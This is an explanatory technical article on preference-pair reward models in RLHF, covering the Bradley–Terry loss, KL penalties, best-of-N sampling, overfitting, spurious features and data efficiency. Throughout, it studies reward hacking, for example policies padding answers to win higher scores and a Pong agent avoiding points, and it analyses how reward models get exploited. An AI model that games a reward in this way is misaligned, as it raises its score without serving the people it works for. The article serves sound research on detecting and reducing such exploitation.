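# Reward hacking and reward models trained on preference pairs: data efficiency, exploitability and robustness

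## What is a reward model trained on preference pairs, and what is reward hacking?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train language models on tasks where a program can't check the answer, such as striking the right tone in a letter of apology. A training run produces far more responses than people could grade by hand, so the reward model is trained to predict human preferences. Its training data usually consists of preference pairs, each containing two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one a person preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to human preferences and then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores more highly.

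The procedure has two known weaknesses. A reward model needs many comparisons before its scores are useful, and a language model trained hard to increase those scores often scores higher without giving better answers. This second weakness is usually called reward hacking.

### From sampled responses to a trained policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy maps situations to actions. In RLHF, the situation is a prompt, the action is a complete response, and the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to each possible response to the prompt. Training normally begins with a model that has learned to imitate answers written by people. This starting model is called the reference policy, and developers measure how far the policy later drifts from it.

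Developers first sample two or more responses to each of many prompts, and people compare the responses and mark the better one. The developers then fit a reward model to these choices and adjust the policy so that its responses score higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking the latest sources. The annotator preferred the second answer. The training data for a reward model contain the two responses and that choice, but don't record whether the annotator chose on the basis of the fact, the caveat or the greater length.

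*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. The paper, a joint work of OpenAI and DeepMind, brought learning from comparisons to deep reinforcement learning and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one. A reward network learned from their choices while the agent trained on the network's predictions. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a behavior for which nobody had a reward function.

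Other researchers soon applied the idea to language models, at first for narrow tasks such as summarization. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general instructions and introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked responses, and the dataset for the reward model covered 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from each prompt together in training. Contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

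### The Bradley–Terry model and the pairwise logistic loss

A choice between two responses is not yet a score. To get from one to the other, RLHF relies on a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey by Liu and colleagues, derives it in two steps. Each item has a hidden positive strength p, and item A beats item B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r, which may be any real number, gives the form that reward models use:

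P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Suppose a reward model scores response A at 2 and response B at 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because the formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins.

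The pairwise logistic loss measures how badly such a prediction fits the label. For one pair it is

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The loss for this pair is −log 0.73 (about 0.31) if the annotator preferred A, and −log 0.27 (about 1.31) if the annotator preferred B. A model that gave both responses the same score would have a loss of log 2 (about 0.69) in either case. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all pairs, which means choosing the scores that make the observed labels most probable.

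The reward model is usually a language model in which developers have replaced the part that predicts the next word with a small linear layer. This layer turns the model's final internal state into one number. Liu and colleagues point out that training only this layer would amount to logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features.

A model that predicts probabilities suits the data because people disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. But the formula also implies that disagreement approaches zero as the gap in quality grows. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this, because people sometimes make mistakes, so they assumed a 10% chance that a person's answer to any given comparison was random.

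### Optimizing the policy

With the reward model fixed, developers train the policy to score well on it, but not at any price. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for drift:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response sampled from the policy π, π_ref is the reference policy, and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy favors responses that the reference policy would rarely give. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without a penalty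 the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues added their penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model".

This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, write out the divergence and collect terms. For any one prompt the objective then equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when π and π_opt coincide.

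The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by an exponential of its reward. If the earlier responses with scores 2 and 1 are the only two possible, and the reference policy gives them equal probability, then with β = 1 the optimal policy picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, the higher-scoring response is exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. A response with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability at any β.

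For a real language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute. Developers therefore approach the optimum by reinforcement learning, commonly with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and shifts probability towards the better ones in small steps. Rafailov and colleagues avoided both computing the sum and training a separate reward model. They solved the formula for the reward and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model, where Z(x) cancels. They then trained the policy directly on the preference pairs.

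There is also a way to optimize against a reward model that involves no training of the policy at all. In best-of-N sampling, the reference policy produces N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger N means harder optimization. The conventional value for the resulting drift is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 1,000 this comes to about 5.9 nats. If no two responses tie, the rank of a random response behaves like a uniform random number u between 0 and 1, and the largest of N such numbers has the density N·u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winning responses gives the formula above.

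Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the expression, which much of the literature treats as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-N can do no more than always return the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when every response is so improbable that N samples will hardly ever contain a repeat, which is a fair assumption for long free-form answers but not for short factual replies.

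### Proxy reward, gold reward and the two kinds of failure

The proxy reward is the score that the policy is trained to raise. It stands in for true quality, which developers want but cannot observe directly. Experiments on reward models still need some measure of true quality, called the gold reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. This model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They could then optimize against a proxy and check the gold reward at every point, which would have been very expensive with human labels. The setup is somewhat less realistic, because a gold model never contradicts itself as people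 do, and its scores count as the true reward only because the experimenters chose to treat them that way.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving true quality, or while worsening it. The standard example is a policy that pads its answers because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. An earlier example comes from the video game Pong. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training rather than throughout, the reward network captured only part of the goal, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), traces such behavior to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. The survey also reports a stricter definition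 by Skalse and colleagues, under which hacking requires that true performance falls. The looser definition is more useful for language models, since padding can raise an answer's score without making the answer better or worse.

Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. The same thing can happen in best-of-N sampling, which involves no training, as N grows. Suppose both rewards start at 0. After some training, the proxy reward is 1.0 and the gold reward is 0.6. After more training, the proxy reward has risen to 2.0, but the gold reward has fallen to 0.4. Overoptimization began between those two measurements.

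Reward hacking and overoptimization are worth distinguishing, although the literature often runs them together and Wang and colleagues list overoptimization among the synonyms and near-synonyms of reward hacking. Hacking concerns how a policy earns its score, so finding it requires reading the responses. A researcher with a gold reward can detect overoptimization without reading any, by checking whether the proxy and gold reward curves diverge. Hacking can also start well before they do. In the invented run, some answers may have gained points through padding alone while real improvements elsewhere kept the average gold reward climbing.

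### Where preference reward models are used in 2026

RLHF once supplied the reward for nearly everything a chat model learned after its initial training on text. For mathematics and code, developers now mostly use rewards based on automatic checks, such as comparing a final answer with a known solution or running tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, advises practitioners to make tasks checkable where they can and to use learned reward models for open-ended requests where they can't. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division and adds that production pipelines often combine the two kinds of reward.

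Even on open-ended tasks, rubrics offer an alternative to preference reward models. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as lists of explicit criteria that an LLM judge (a language model that assesses responses) checks one by one before the results are combined into a single number. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) dropped conventional reward models and trained the policy itself to grade responses with the help of rubrics. This is only one developer's choice, though a prominent one, and *Open Rubric System* (2026), which itself proposes a rubric method, still calls scalar reward models trained on preference pairs the standard interface in RLHF.

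There is some evidence that preference reward models are useful. Yin and colleagues trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. A copy trained on chat prompts with a preference reward model scored 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, compared with 29.9% for a copy trained on mathematics with a program as checker. On a standard mathematics test, the two scored almost the same, 79.2% and 79.8%. Most of the difference on AlpacaEval depended on having open-ended prompts as well as a reward model, since switching from the checker to the reward model on mathematics prompts added only 4.4 points. A language model judged the AlpacaEval answers, so those scores too are a proxy for what people would prefer.

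## What does the pairwise logistic loss teach, and what does it leave open?

Some weaknesses of reward models follow from the pairwise logistic loss, which depends only on the score gap in each pair. Others come from the preference data or the network, and would remain with a different loss.

### How each pair changes the scores

Write Δ for the score gap, r_preferred − r_rejected. The loss for one pair is −log σ(Δ), which equals log(1 + exp(−Δ)). Its derivative with respect to Δ is

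−exp(−Δ) / (1 + exp(−Δ)) = σ(Δ) − 1

The scores depend on the network's parameters, so by the chain rule the gradient with respect to those parameters is

∇loss = −(1 − σ(Δ)) · ∇(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Gradient descent raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's. The factor 1 − σ(Δ) scales the pair's gradient. It is the probability the model assigns to the opposite of the annotator's choice, and it shrinks towards zero as the score gap Δ grows.

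| Score gap | Predicted probability of the label | Loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no further effect, so training concentrates on the pairs it gets wrong. Labeling mistakes can therefore have a large effect. If the model correctly scores one response five points above another, a wrong label on that pair produces a gradient about 150 times as large as a correct label would.

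When people disagree about a pair, their labels pull the reward gap Δ in opposite directions. If 73 out of 100 prefer response A, the pulls balance when 73 · (1 − σ(Δ)) = 27 · σ(Δ), which gives σ(Δ) = 0.73 and a gap of about 1. In general, the gap settles at log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer A. It therefore measures how reliably people choose one response over the other, not how much better that response is. A trivial improvement that everyone notices produces a larger gap than an important one that half the annotators miss.

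The other factor in the gradient, ∇(r_preferred − r_rejected), depends on the network. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Distance Distracts* that this factor tends to be small when the network represents the two responses similarly. For the final linear layer, the size of the gradient is exactly the pull times the distance between the network's internal states for the two responses. Two programs that differ by one logical error therefore produce a weak update even if the model ranks them wrongly, while a refusal and a harmful answer produce a strong one.

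Xie and colleagues counteracted this by giving more weight to pairs with similar representations. Accuracy on the reasoning questions of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, rose by 3 to 8 percentage points across two base models and two datasets, but average accuracy over all categories rose by less than 2 points. By the chain rule, the same factor appears in the gradient of any loss computed from the score gap, so changing the formula for the pull would not remove it. The problem is therefore broader than a bias of the Bradley–Terry loss, which is how Xie and colleagues present it.

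### Scores for different prompts have no common zero

Adding any number c(x) to the score of every response to a prompt x doesn't change the gap between the scores in each pair, so it doesn't change the loss. A reward model could score all recipes around 100 and all legal letters around 0, and comparisons between two recipes or two letters would not penalize this difference.

Adding c(x) to the reward doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, which only compares responses to one prompt. It also doesn't change the optimal policy under the KL penalty, because it multiplies every response's weight by exp(c(x) / β), and dividing by Z(x) cancels that factor. However, PPO only approximates that optimum, and according to *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025), scores that are poorly calibrated across prompts can make policy training unstable.

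The constants also matter when developers combine several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the median or minimum of the models' scores is meaningless if those scores include different constants. They added a small penalty on (r_preferred + r_rejected)², which draws the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero and so fixes the constant.

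Filtering training data, where developers keep the highest-scoring responses from many prompts, also depends on the constants. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested whether the constants that networks learn help or hurt. They took six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and subtracted from each score the mean score of other responses to the same prompt. This preserves every ranking within a prompt, but the top-scoring 30% of responses then had lower human ratings for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

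Three of the six models were trained on preference pairs, and they lost 0.15 to 0.33 points. Their constants evidently carried useful information, although the loss did not require it. One plausible reason is that the network uses the same features for every prompt, so what it learns about good answers to one prompt carries over to others. But the information is unreliable. On a second dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores and for essentially none of the variation in human ratings.

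Fitting scores to absolute ratings determines the constant that the pairwise loss leaves free for each prompt, because a wrong constant increases the error. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model both ways on the same data, the version fitted to ratings selected responses rated 0.18 points higher than those the Bradley–Terry version selected. Comparisons across prompts would also help, since they tie the constants together. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory doesn't require compared responses to share a prompt.

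### Perfectly ranked data push scores towards infinity

If a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores doubles the gap between the two scores in each pair and lowers the loss on every pair. When a gap grows from 1 to 2, the loss drops from 0.31 to 0.13, and at a gap of 10 it is about 0.00005. The loss never reaches zero, so no finite set of scores minimizes it, and the network can keep lowering it by enlarging its final weights or its internal states.

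In practice, the gap between a pair's scores grows more slowly as it widens, because the gradient shrinks. If gradient descent could adjust a single pair's gap freely, the gap would grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. The size of the scores therefore depends on how long training ran as well as on what annotators preferred.

Statisticians have known about the problem since 1957, when Ford identified the condition that prevents it. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, restate his condition for sports teams. The estimated strengths are all finite only if, however the teams are split into two groups, each group has won at least one game against the other. If each response had its own freely adjustable score, preference data for language models would fail this condition almost everywhere, because most responses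 appear in only one pair or a few. A network shares its parameters across responses, so contradictory labels on similar pairs can keep the scores finite, unless the network is large enough to memorize them.

This is a fault of the logistic loss, since squared error on ratings gives each score a finite target. Developers can also keep the logistic loss and add a regularization term. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL penalty, which keeps the best-fitting preference probabilities away from 0 and 1.

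### Reward overfitting on rarely compared responses

Unbounded scores are most harmful where comparisons are scarce. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gave an early analysis of this by reducing RLHF to a multi-armed bandit, which has a few options, called arms, and no prompts or neural network.

In one example, three arms have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare arm 1 with arm 2 a thousand times, and arm 1 with arm 3 once. The thousand comparisons put the fitted gap between arms 1 and 2 close to its true value of 1. But a reward model can always rank a single comparison perfectly, so the fitted gap between arms 1 and 3 is infinite, whichever arm the annotator picks. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the annotator picks arm 3 with probability 0.27. When that happens, arm 1 scores infinitely far below arm 3, and a policy that maximizes the score without a KL penalty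 always picks arm 3.

More data do not help if the coverage stays this uneven. For any dataset size above 500 comparisons, Zhu and colleagues constructed a three-arm problem in which the fitted scores do arbitrarily worse than the true rewards on new comparisons, with probability at least 0.09. On average, one comparison in the dataset involves arm 3. The chance that exactly one does is about 0.37, and the chance that its label is misleading is 0.27, so both happen with probability just under 0.10.

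Reward overfitting is the stage of training at which a reward model's loss on new comparisons rises. Developers commonly avoid it by stopping after one pass through the data, and the bandit example shows why this works. If all arms start with equal scores, one gradient step makes each arm's score proportional to its wins minus its losses. Arm 1, the best arm, would typically have about 460 more wins than losses, while arm 3 can have at most one more. Arm 1 therefore gets the highest score even if it lost its only comparison with arm 3. However, the scores also depend on how often annotators saw each arm, so a good arm that was rarely compared gets a middling score.

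Iterative data smoothing is meant to allow longer training. After each pass, it moves every label part of the way towards the model's own prediction:

new label = (1 − β) · old label + β · σ(score gap)

Here β is a small step size, unrelated to the KL penalty. Labels start at 1 for the observed preference. When a pair has many comparisons, its scores quickly come to match the observed frequencies, before the labels have changed much. When a pair is rare, its scores hardly move and the prediction stays near one half. The label then moves towards one half as well, so the loss no longer pushes the score difference towards infinity.

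The method still depends on when training stops. Zhu and colleagues' equations for it have only one equilibrium, where the gap is zero and the label is one half, so very long training would erase even well-supported preferences. Their guarantee covers the period before that happens.

They also tested smoothing on neural networks. A 6-billion-parameter gold reward model relabeled a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters learned from the new labels. With the standard loss, the reward models began to overfit after one or two passes, and policies trained against them overoptimized within a few thousand steps. With smoothing, the gold reward and the loss on new comparisons both kept improving.

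Zhu and colleagues say the root cause of both reward overfitting and overoptimization is how the loss behaves on unevenly covered data, but they concede that bias may also contribute. Their experiments were unlikely to reveal bias in the labels, because the same model supplied the labels and defined true quality. Whether bias contributes matters because collecting more comparisons of the same responses averages out random error but not bias.

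### Responses unlike those compared

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the network can represent them, minimizing the loss on unlimited data recovers the right probability for essentially every pair that could have occurred in the dataset. If the choices don't follow the model, the fit converges to the nearest Bradley–Terry approximation. The theorem gives no guarantee for pairs that could not have occurred in the dataset, which the network still scores by extrapolating from the features it has learned.

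Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much this extrapolation varies. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each. On held-out pairs from two preference datasets, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 25 reward models of each size was below one percentage point. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 new responses, they disagreed more than half the time. The training pairs did not contain enough information to determine which choice was right, and using a different loss on the same pairs would not add any.

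### How a spurious feature gains weight

A spurious feature goes with preference in the data but is not what makes a response good. Suppose length is the only feature a reward model can detect, so that a response's score is w times its length. In 70% of training pairs the preferred response is one unit longer, and in the other 30% it is one unit shorter. The average loss is

L(w) = −0.7 · log σ(w) − 0.3 · log σ(−w)

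Its derivative is σ(w) − 0.7, which is zero at w = log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The model then gives the longer response a 70% chance of winning, which is exactly right for the pairs in the data.

If a response is five units longer than its rival, the reward gap is about 4.24 and the implied win rate is about 99%, because each extra unit multiplies the odds by 7/3. No annotator saw such a pair, and readers might well find the longer text tedious. A million more training pairs like the existing ones would only make the estimated weight of 0.85 more precise.

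These data could have come from annotators who like longer answers. They could also have come from annotators who care only about correctness, if the correct answer happened to be longer 70% of the time. In the second case, the model still puts weight on length because it cannot detect correctness.

The arithmetic is similar with many features. *ENCORE* (2025) derives the gradient for one feature's weight as a sum over pairs of the prediction error times the difference in that feature. Any feature that helps to predict the remaining errors therefore gains weight. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways this can happen. Preferred responses may have more of the feature on average, or the feature may be correlated with real quality and inherit some of quality's predictive power. Their analysis concerns direct preference optimization with a linear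 implicit reward, but the loss has the same form.

They argue that more comparisons from the same distribution do not remove the reliance on a spurious feature. This is true when the network represents quality poorly or when annotators themselves favor the feature. But if choices followed the Bradley–Terry model and depended only on features that the reward model also represented correctly, then with enough comparisons logistic regression would give the spurious feature zero weight.

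Real datasets vary in how strongly they favor length. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had the strongest association with people's ratings of any response feature. Even so, feature weights estimated from first turns predicted later choices only 54.8% of the time, barely better than chance. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined data in which preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a much weaker signal than in the 70% example.

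*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) found that a reward model had picked up another feature from its training pairs. The preferred responses in one set of pairs were politer, but they also contained 37% more hedges (qualifying words). Training on these pairs raised the correlation between the difference in the model's scores for two responses and the difference in their hedges from 0.07 to 0.26. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues that spurious features are more likely when developers generate the pairs with only a few language models, whose habits can reveal which response is the preferred one.

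Replacing the logistic loss would not solve the length problem. Suppose developers fitted the same one-feature model by least squares, with a target gap of 1 for every pair. The best weight would be 0.4, and a response five units longer would score 2 points higher, twice the target gap. Adding ties to the data does help. Moya and colleagues add pairs of equally good responses that differ in the spurious feature, and label one of the two as the winner at random. If half the pairs in the length example were such ties, the longer response would win 60% of the time overall. The weight fitted with the logistic loss would fall from 0.85 to 0.41, and the implied win rate for a response five units longer would fall from 99% to 88%.

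## Why does a reward model need so many comparisons?

A preference label has two possible values, so it contains at most one bit of information, however long the responses are. An annotator may spend ten minutes checking two programs line by line, but the label records only which one they preferred.

Most labels contain much less than one bit about quality. Suppose one of two responses is better by a score gap of 1, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The annotator picks the better response 73% of the time, so the label provides only 0.16 bits about which one it is.

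A single label contains almost no information about how much better the winner is. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, measured this with data from a perception experiment. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, each time picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gap was known. One choice contained 0.33 bits about the signed gap, which includes its direction, but only 0.0001 bits about its size. This is because, if either option is equally likely to be the better one, each wins half the time overall, whether the gap is large or small.

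### How precisely repeated labels measure a gap

Many labels on the same pair do reveal the gap, through the share of annotators who choose each response. Fisher information measures how much each label adds. Let p be the probability that response A wins. The derivative of the label's log-likelihood with respect to the gap is 1 − p if A wins and −p if it loses. Fisher information is the variance of this derivative:

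p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

With n independent labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1 / √(n · p(1 − p)).

| Score gap | Probability that the better response wins | Fisher information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 400 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 510 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 15,000 |

At a reward gap of 5, the worse response wins about once in 150 comparisons, and estimating the gap depends on counting those rare wins. Developers seldom need to measure such a large gap to rank responses, but its size matters in policy training. With β = 1, increasing the gap from 5 to 8 multiplies the optimal policy's odds of choosing the better response over the worse one by about 20.

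Although each label is most informative about the reward gap when two responses are close, close pairs still need many labels because the gap is small compared with the error in estimating it. If the gap is 1, the majority of 11 labels picks the better response about 95% of the time. If the gap is 0.1, the same reliability takes about 1,100 labels.

Preference datasets rarely have more than a few labels per pair, so a reward model has to combine evidence from different pairs through shared features. For a linear reward, Liu and colleagues give the information in one comparison as p(1 − p) multiplied by the outer product of the feature difference with itself, where p is the probability that the first response is preferred. With a single feature whose true weight is 1, this is p(1 − p)d², where d is the difference in that feature between the two responses. The information is 0.0025 at d = 0.1,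 peaks at 0.44 near d = 2.4, and falls to 0.17 at d = 5. The most useful pairs therefore differ clearly, but not so much that the outcome is nearly certain, which is the idea behind actively selecting pairs.

### How often annotators disagree

If every pair had the same reward gap, two annotators would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is the probability that each one prefers the better response. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would then imply p = 0.84 and a gap of about 1.6, so roughly one label in six would favor the worse response.

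Disagreement of this kind helps to measure the gap, but careless answers do not. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. At that rate, the Fisher information falls from 0.25 to 0.20 at a gap of 0, from 0.045 to 0.020 at a gap of 3, and by about nine-tenths at a gap of 5. At a gap of 5, almost every vote for the worse response is a careless answer, which contains no information about the gap.

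*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair. Agreement was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators chose different winners and at least one of them had a strong preference.

Most of these conflicts came from taste or unclear prompts. For example, annotators split over two models' answers to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the conflicts that the researchers sampled from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. Collecting more labels would give a more precise estimate of such a split but would not eliminate it.

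Reward models did not reproduce disagreement among annotators well. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on majority votes and, separately, on every individual label. Both versions preferred one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

Labels also depend on who gives them. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test on 209 pairs of responses in which annotators could choose either response or call them equal. Trained experts matched GPT-4's labels 64% of the time and annotators hired from the general public 44%, while random guessing would match about a third. Since GPT-4's labels can be wrong, the test shows that the two groups labeled differently but not that the experts were right. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators answer without having a preference, and that researchers don't yet have tools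 to identify those labels.

### A bound for linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved how fast the error shrinks when pairs share features. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, as when developers train only a reward model's final layer, and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Leaving out a regularization term, their bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

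error ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n))

Here n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. The error is the root-mean-square difference between fitted and true score gaps over the pairs in the dataset. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

The constant γ depends on G, the largest score gap that the assumptions allow:

γ = 1 / (2 + exp(G) + exp(−G))

This equals p(1 − p) at a gap of G, which is also the curvature of the logistic loss there. Where the curvature is low, a wide range of gaps fits the labels almost equally well. The proof needs a minimum curvature that holds for every pair, so it uses the value at the widest gap. The number of comparisons that the bound requires is proportional to 1/γ², which is 26 for G = 1, 490 for G = 3 and 22,600 for G = 5. (Zhu and colleagues take G to be the largest possible score. Two scores of opposite sign can differ by twice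 that, and their theorem on rankings uses the doubled value.)

The bound probably exaggerates this effect, since it is calculated as if every pair had the widest gap. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, derived upper and lower bounds on the error of the best possible method under the Bradley–Terry model. Their upper bound also grows exponentially with the range of scores, but their lower bound doesn't grow at all. The theory therefore leaves open how many of the extra comparisons are unavoidable.

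The number of comparisons needed also grows with the number of features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. With d features and n comparisons, the usual large-sample approximation for the mean squared error is d / (n · p(1 − p)). If p(1 − p) is 0.14, as InstructGPT's agreement rate implies, a root-mean-square error of 0.5 takes about 120,000 comparisons. But Zhu and colleagues note that the features of meaningful text usually vary in far fewer directions. With 100 directions, about 3,000 comparisons would be enough.

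Counting pairs can also overstate how much data there is. One of InstructGPT's nine-response rankings yields 36 pairs, which could contain up to 36 bits if they were independent. But nine responses have only 362,880 possible orders, so the ranking contains at most 18.5 bits. Zhu and colleagues proved that splitting rankings into pairs still leads to the right weights, but that fitting the likelihood of the whole ranking makes better use of large samples.

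A small error on the compared pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy, as the bandit with a rarely compared arm showed. Zhu and colleagues describe a similar problem with four options, where the expected loss of reward is at least 0.1 however many comparisons are collected. How the amount of data affects the reward a real policy can reach is an empirical question, which Gao and colleagues studied.

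### When one score per response cannot fit the preferences

These calculations assume that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. According to Pukdee and colleagues, it is correct exactly when, for each prompt, there is a positive function h such that the odds of response y beating response y′ are h(y) / h(y′). The score is then the logarithm of h.

They proved that the condition holds whenever preferred and rejected responses come from two separate distributions and are independent given the prompt. The score is then

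r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x))

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of the response among preferred and rejected responses. A developer who samples every preferred response from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model meets this condition exactly. However, the resulting score measures how typical a response is of the strong model, including its habits of style. Independence fails if the developer instead writes each preferred response by editing the rejected one, and the Bradley–Terry model may then be wrong for the data.

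A reward model that gives each response a single score must be wrong when preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the model predicts 50% for every pair, an error of about 17 percentage points that no amount of data removes.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this by adding cycles to synthetic preferences over 16 items without changing the best-fitting scores. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in predicted probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 without cycles, and from 0.102 to 0.066 with them. The scores slowly approached the same target in both cases. Without cycles, about a thousand times as much data reduced the error in the scores from 0.24 to 0.10. If the error had shrunk in inverse proportion to the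 square root of the number of comparisons, it would have fallen to less than 0.01.

### Margin and connectivity

A reward model orders a pair wrongly only if its error in the gap is at least as large as the true gap. Pukdee and colleagues turn this into a bound on accuracy for cases where the network can represent the true scores. For any threshold k > 0,

accuracy ≥ P(|true gap| ≥ k) − D · E / (k² · λ)

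The first term is the share of test pairs with a true gap, or margin, of at least k. The second term limits how many of those pairs the model can get wrong. E is an error term that shrinks with more data, D is a constant, and λ is the connectivity between the training comparisons and the test responses.

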